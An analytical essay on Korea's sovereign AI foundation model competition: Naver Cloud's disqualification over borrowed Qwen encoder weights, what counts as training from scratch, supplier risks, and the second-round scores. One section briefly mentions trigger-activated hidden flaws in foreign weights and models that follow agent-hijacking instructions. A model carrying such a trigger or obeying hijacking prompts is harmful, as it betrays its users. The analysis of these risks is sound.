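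Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, announced the first-round results on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the ministry judged originality on technical, policy and ethical grounds. Technically, a team had to train its model from scratch, though it could use open-source tools. The policy condition was freedom from outside licensing constraints, and the ethical condition was transparency and respect for open-source licences.

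Naver failed the technical test because it had not initialised and trained its encoders' weights itself, though the encoders raised no licensing problem. In Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*, Ryu likens the use of existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning experience.

The ministry's explanation seems to refer to the 8B Omni. According to Inven Global, the ministry said at the briefing that Naver's technical report described using an open model's weights unchanged for its "video and audio encoders". The 8B Omni report describes a frozen audio encoder, while the 32B Think report describes no audio encoder and says that Naver kept training the vision encoder. Jie, in a report for the business site The Investor, linked the decision to the Qwen2.5-VL 32B encoder and wrote that Naver had adopted it in a form that did not allow updates. That contradicts Naver's account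 of both models. The ministry's reference to a frozen "video" encoder is accurate only if the ministry meant the image tokenizer.

Ryu's remarks also left it unclear whether updating a borrowed encoder would have been enough. When asked whether teams could use outside encoders, the ministry replied that this was common and that the problem was using the weights "in a frozen state". But Ryu also said that a team starting from an open model should have completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data. The encoder in the 32B Think began with Alibaba's weights and then changed during Naver's training. Such an encoder would be acceptable under the first answer but not the second.

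The stricter answer fits the rest of the competition better. SK Telecom updated the weights it took from Qwen when it made A.X 4.0, and nobody thinks this made the model eligible. A looser rule for encoders would be odd unless the ministry had decided that encoders matter less, and in that case Naver's defence deserved more consideration.

Resetting a model's weights matters only when they come from another developer. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage initialised its second-round model from the first Solar Open, and the ministry kept the company in the competition that August.

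The ministry said all the other teams had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. Experts criticised Upstage and SK Telecom over how they had credited their sources, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether they passed. Poor crediting may have lost them points in the expert review, but outsiders can't check because the ministry withheld most of the scores.

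LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100 and led all three parts of the evaluation. The average for the five teams was 79.7. SK Telecom tied with LG for the top score, 9.2 out of 10, on the benchmarks run by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. There had been little argument over borrowing in LG's model, EXAONE. AJP reported on the eve of the ruling that neither LG nor NC AI had faced the kind of scrutiny the other three teams had, and that LG had used no Chinese modules.

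NC AI was eliminated because it had the lowest score, according to Kan and colleagues. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so Naver Cloud would have advanced if it had met the originality requirement. Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete for the place the ministry then reopened.

### Could Naver Cloud have known the rule?

The ministry said it had explained the criteria in the original notice and at a briefing session, and that Naver had never asked about encoders. After the controversy began, Naver argued that the borrowed encoder was only a small part of the model. The ministry said the evaluation was over by then and it could not take this argument into account.

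Kan and colleagues give a less flattering account, in which the government settled the rules only after the teams had submitted their models. They write that it accepted foreign architectures but required even auxiliary components to have weights trained from scratch. An industry official likewise told Digital Today that the criteria left substantial room for interpretation.

The ministry's public statements in January support the critics. On 3 January KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry looked for random initialisation and a complete training record, and that a model reusing any pre-trained weights would not count as "from scratch". But an official said that month that there were no specific criteria for the phrase, and AJP reported that the ministry was still declining to clarify the matter the day before the ruling. Even the clearest of these statements came after the teams had presented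 their models. At the briefing, the ministry promised more specific standards, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done directly.

Naver would have had reason to expect trouble over a foreign language model, but the published rule did not make clear whether foreign encoders were allowed. Naver still took an avoidable risk by using Chinese weights in a competition about technological independence when it could have asked first whether they were permitted.

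Naver has since shown that it can do without the Qwen parts. In June 2026, five months after the ruling, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) introduced the company's own audio encoder and a vision encoder of about 637 million parameters, trained from random weights. A 4-billion-parameter model using both beat the 8B Omni on every image, document and video test that Naver reported. The encoders don't account for all of the improvement, because the newer model also went through reinforcement learning, which the 8B Omni had not. But the result makes Naver's claim that the Qwen parts were replaceable look credible. The teams also had about five months to build their first-round models, so Naver could probably have met the rule if the ministry had stated it clearly at the start.

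## Does sovereign AI require training from scratch?

A country can keep running a foreign model it has downloaded whatever the supplier does, so it doesn't need to train one from scratch to protect itself against a sudden cut-off. The better reason to train from scratch is that foreign labs may one day stop releasing models worth downloading. Koreans disagree about how seriously to take that possibility and about what "independent" means.

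### Four standards of independence

The strictest standard requires an original architecture. The Asia Business Daily's *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise* reports that some in the industry think teams receiving so much public money and computing power should design their own. After the ministry removed Naver Cloud and reopened the competition, the startups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs both stressed their unique architectures when they entered.

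Hardly anyone meets this standard. An industry representative told the newspaper that all five first-round teams seemed to have started from Chinese architectures, including the winner, LG AI Research. Lee Jaehui, a computer science professor at Seoul National University, thinks it unreasonable to emphasize independence so much when open models are the norm and competitors constantly learn from and imitate each other. Borrowing a published design also creates little dependence, because the lab that published it can't take it back. If foreign labs stopped publishing, a country that had only ever copied would fall behind, but funding research into new designs would address that risk better than disqualifying a good model that uses old ones.

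Since its ruling on Naver Cloud, the ministry has required each team to train the weights itself. Kan and colleagues go further and argue that a country fully escapes dependence only if it pre-trains its own model and runs it on its own chips. The main objection to the ministry's requirement is that it covers only the weights, not anything else a foreign supplier can provide. SK Telecom, for example, met the requirement with A.X K1 while using models built on Qwen to prepare the training data.

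On 27 January 2026, twelve days after the ruling, the ministry offered what The Asia Business Daily called a compromise. A senior official said teams could use global open models if they clearly demonstrated their own distinctive development ability, including in pre-training. Applicants for the vacant place had to prove this with evidence such as training-loss logs and international leaderboard results.

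It is unclear how much this changed. The official probably meant that teams could borrow designs and code as long as they trained the weights, which the ministry had already said on 15 January. Taken literally, "use" could also cover a Qwen base with enough further training, but such a model could be quickly detected from its loss log, and the official gave no sign of withdrawing the ruling.

A looser standard requires only that a country have the legal right and the practical means to run and change a model. NEDO's prize rules in Japan work roughly this way. Lee Jaehui's remarks lean in this direction, though Lee did not say that a derivative model would be sovereign. Choi Byungho of Korea University, interviewed in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), says that sovereign AI has to suit Korea's manufacturing, language, culture and security needs and reach a certain level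 of intelligence. A derivative model could do all of that, but the country would still have to wait for a foreign lab to make the next base model.

Finally, Korea could simply use the best foreign models. In *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유*, 이 (2026) describes this as the core of the criticism of the project, but argues against it. American models perform better, Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and 23.45 million people in Korea were using ChatGPT each month by April 2026. 이, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, doesn't name anyone who holds the view. But a ministry official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Urgent Need for K-AI* recalled that some people were sceptical of the project at the start because good foreign models already existed. The official said the mood had since improved because of what the American government did in June.

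### What a foreign supplier can take away

Anthropic, an American lab, released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026, and three days later they went offline worldwide. According to 이, the US Commerce Department had cited national security and ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, and restoring service took 19 days. Kan and colleagues also describe a temporary government ban on Fable 5, and say OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra met similar delays. Lee Jinwon, technology chief of the Korean chip company HyperAccel, told The Asia Business Daily that people now feared such controls could return at any time.

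The episode is a strong argument against running a government or a bank entirely on someone else's servers. It is much weaker evidence about who should train the weights, because a Korean company running A.X 4.0 on its own machines would not have been affected.

The other risks divide up differently:

| Risk | Foreign model used online | Downloaded derivative, such as A.X 4.0 | Model trained from scratch in Korea |
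|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier cuts off access | Stops working | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Supplier closes later versions | Still available, if the supplier sells access | Keeps working but falls behind | Korea can train a successor |
| Supplier tightens its licence | New terms can apply to everyone | Existing copy keeps its terms, but later versions may not | No effect |
| Foreign weights contain a hidden flaw | Exposed, with little chance to inspect | Exposed, but able to test and retrain | Inherits no weights, though the data may carry flaws |

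The second row is the best case for domestic training. Kan and colleagues imagine a company in 2028 with valuable work that has to stay on its own machines. The company has to use a 2027 model because nobody has released a better one. Further training on Korean text would improve that model, but probably not enough to match a newer generation.

Licences are already getting stricter. Kan and colleagues report that any business earning more than $20 million a year from serving models must negotiate separately with the Chinese lab Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. A Korean carrier selling access to a Kimi derivative could easily earn more than that. It could avoid the clause by staying with an older base model, so a tighter licence would harm it in much the same way as a closed release, but more slowly.

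Hidden flaws are the hardest risk to judge. 이 cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, a US government AI testing centre, which found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions in attempts to hijack an AI agent. Ordinary testing caught this weakness, and it concerns DeepSeek's models, so it is weak evidence about Qwen. The greater worry is a flaw that appears only in response to a rare trigger, which ordinary testing could miss and further training might leave in place. A model trained from random weights can't inherit such a flaw from a base model, but it can still pick up flaws from training data that other models generated.

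None of the four standards deals with chips. SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif all trained their models on Nvidia hardware. 이 (2026) reports in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* that the Korean firms FuriosaAI and Rebellions can now supply more than 20,000 AI chips a year, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia in scale and software. If Washington restricted Nvidia's exports to Korea, the models already running there would still work, whoever had trained them, but Korea would have trouble training new ones.

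So a Qwen derivative avoids the cut-off, and its owner can keep using its copy under the current terms. Domestic training is needed to produce a successor, or weights that no foreign lab helped train. Even then, the protection against closed releases comes from *being able* to train a good model. Korea could use adapted foreign models for most work and keep a few teams practised in training models, ready to take over if foreign labs stop releasing open weights. 이 recommends something similar, with a domestic backup for critical systems such as public administration, finance and defence, and purchasing rules that let agencies switch models.

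### Can Korea afford to train its own?

Digitimes reported that in April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models held the top four places on Korea's K-AI Leaderboard, ahead of models from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver. A Korean company could reasonably have questioned paying for a lower-ranked Korean model.

Motif 3's release in July changed the argument. Kan and colleagues estimate that its computing cost $15 million, a tiny sum for a national government. Motif trained it on 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The startup had released its first pre-trained model, with only 2.6 billion parameters, the previous June. Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open-source model from outside China.

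The estimate covers only computing, not Motif's salaries or data, and Motif 3 still trails the best Chinese open models. Even so, its cost shows that a usable fallback is cheap. Matching the leaders costs far more, but a country that wanted only a fallback wouldn't need to match them.

Some supporters also expect domestic models to save money. 이 points to Korea's $6.4 billion deficit in knowledge services in the first half of 2026 and warns that fees for foreign AI will widen it. But 이 also reports that the Bank of Korea says the AI-related sums are still small. A Qwen derivative running in a Korean data centre would save most of the same fees, so the potential savings support using open-weight models at least as much as training from scratch.

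### How the second round treated independence

Motif won the vacant place in February 2026, joining SK Telecom, Upstage and LG. The ministry kept the 40/35/25 split between benchmarks, expert review and user testing. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the expert panel had three members from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. The panel marked each team's strategy and technology, its results and plans, and its likely contribution to the wider economy. The ministry also checked separately that each model met a minimum standard of independence.

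Independence had therefore become mainly a pass-or-fail requirement. In January the ministry had promised that scores would depend on how much of the training a team did itself, but the published breakdown has no separate line for this. The experts may have considered it under technology. Usability, by contrast, explicitly gained weight, rising from 10 points to 15 in the expert marks.

For 25 of the 40 benchmark points, the ministry used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an American testing firm, which combines nine tests of agent work, coding, science and general ability. A Korean public agency's tests supplied the other 15. 장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, give the final totals, and 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, gives the user scores:

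| Team | Artificial Analysis index | User testing (out of 25) | Total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, the team with by far the best index score. Vice minister Ryu said that Motif 3 had done strikingly well on global benchmarks but was rated lower than the others on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*.

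Motif complained that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defends the reduction as a sensible correction for an uncertain measure and notes that the index tests only English. The ministry seems to have simply divided each index score by four, as one would to fit a 100-point scale into 25 points.

User testing affected the result more. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG overall and 4.8 points behind it in user testing. If users had rated the two equally, Motif would have tied with SK Telecom for first place and LG would have been eliminated. The testers, 49 startup heads and 185 members of the public, knew which company had made each model. Nobody has shown that this affected their scores, but it is a bad way to compare a little-known startup with SK Telecom and LG.

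Two side disputes extended the question of independence to training data and investors. AfterQuery, an American data company, announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. Rivals took this as a sign that Motif had trained for the benchmarks. Motif's chief executive replied, in 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*, that the data was meant to make the model better at agent tasks generally. The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, although a firm that sees only a model's answers can't check how it was trained. Either way, a Korean model trained from scratch had relied on a foreign supplier for some of its data. Kan and colleagues also say they heard that the expert reviewers worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad. They find this puzzling, since the competition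 requires teams to release their technology openly.

Motif accepted the result at first, then filed an objection on 27 August asking for detailed scores and a reassessment. But it told Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, that it was not trying to reach the next round. The ministry published the full scores that evening. On 10 September the public agency handling the case notified Motif that it had dismissed the objection. In *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, 김 (2026) reports that the notice gave no reasons and that the ministry promised to explain them separately.

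### A separate frontier project

On 2 October 2026 Ryu set out plans for a second project to build a frontier model that can compete with the world's best. The government would invest about 4.7 trillion won, more than 20 times the 200 billion won it first committed to the five teams, and seek matching private money. Ryu said in 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* that the ministry began rethinking its approach in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the existing project was too small. The new goal is to surpass the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, according to 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*.

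Ryu's briefing left reporters unsure whether the old project would survive, and the ministry clarified that night that it would. The three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models. The ministry expects to finish the third evaluation in mid-February, choose two teams and keep supporting them as planned. Companies outside the competition will also be able to apply for the frontier funding, and the ministry hopes to pick the first recipients as early as February. It has not settled the selection criteria, so we don't yet know whether a frontier team could start from someone else's weights.

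The criteria for the third evaluation were also unfinished in late November. Officials told 이 that they would keep the overall framework, make the expert review more thorough and help users judge more neutrally. The ministry and the teams have discussed hiding company and model names, and an industry source told 김 that this was the likely decision, but the ministry hasn't confirmed it. The changes officials have described concern fairness and usability, and none redefines independence. Ryu wants to avoid another argument like the one with Naver Cloud over who knew the rules, so the ministry plans to have each company confirm in writing that it has understood the criteria once they are final.
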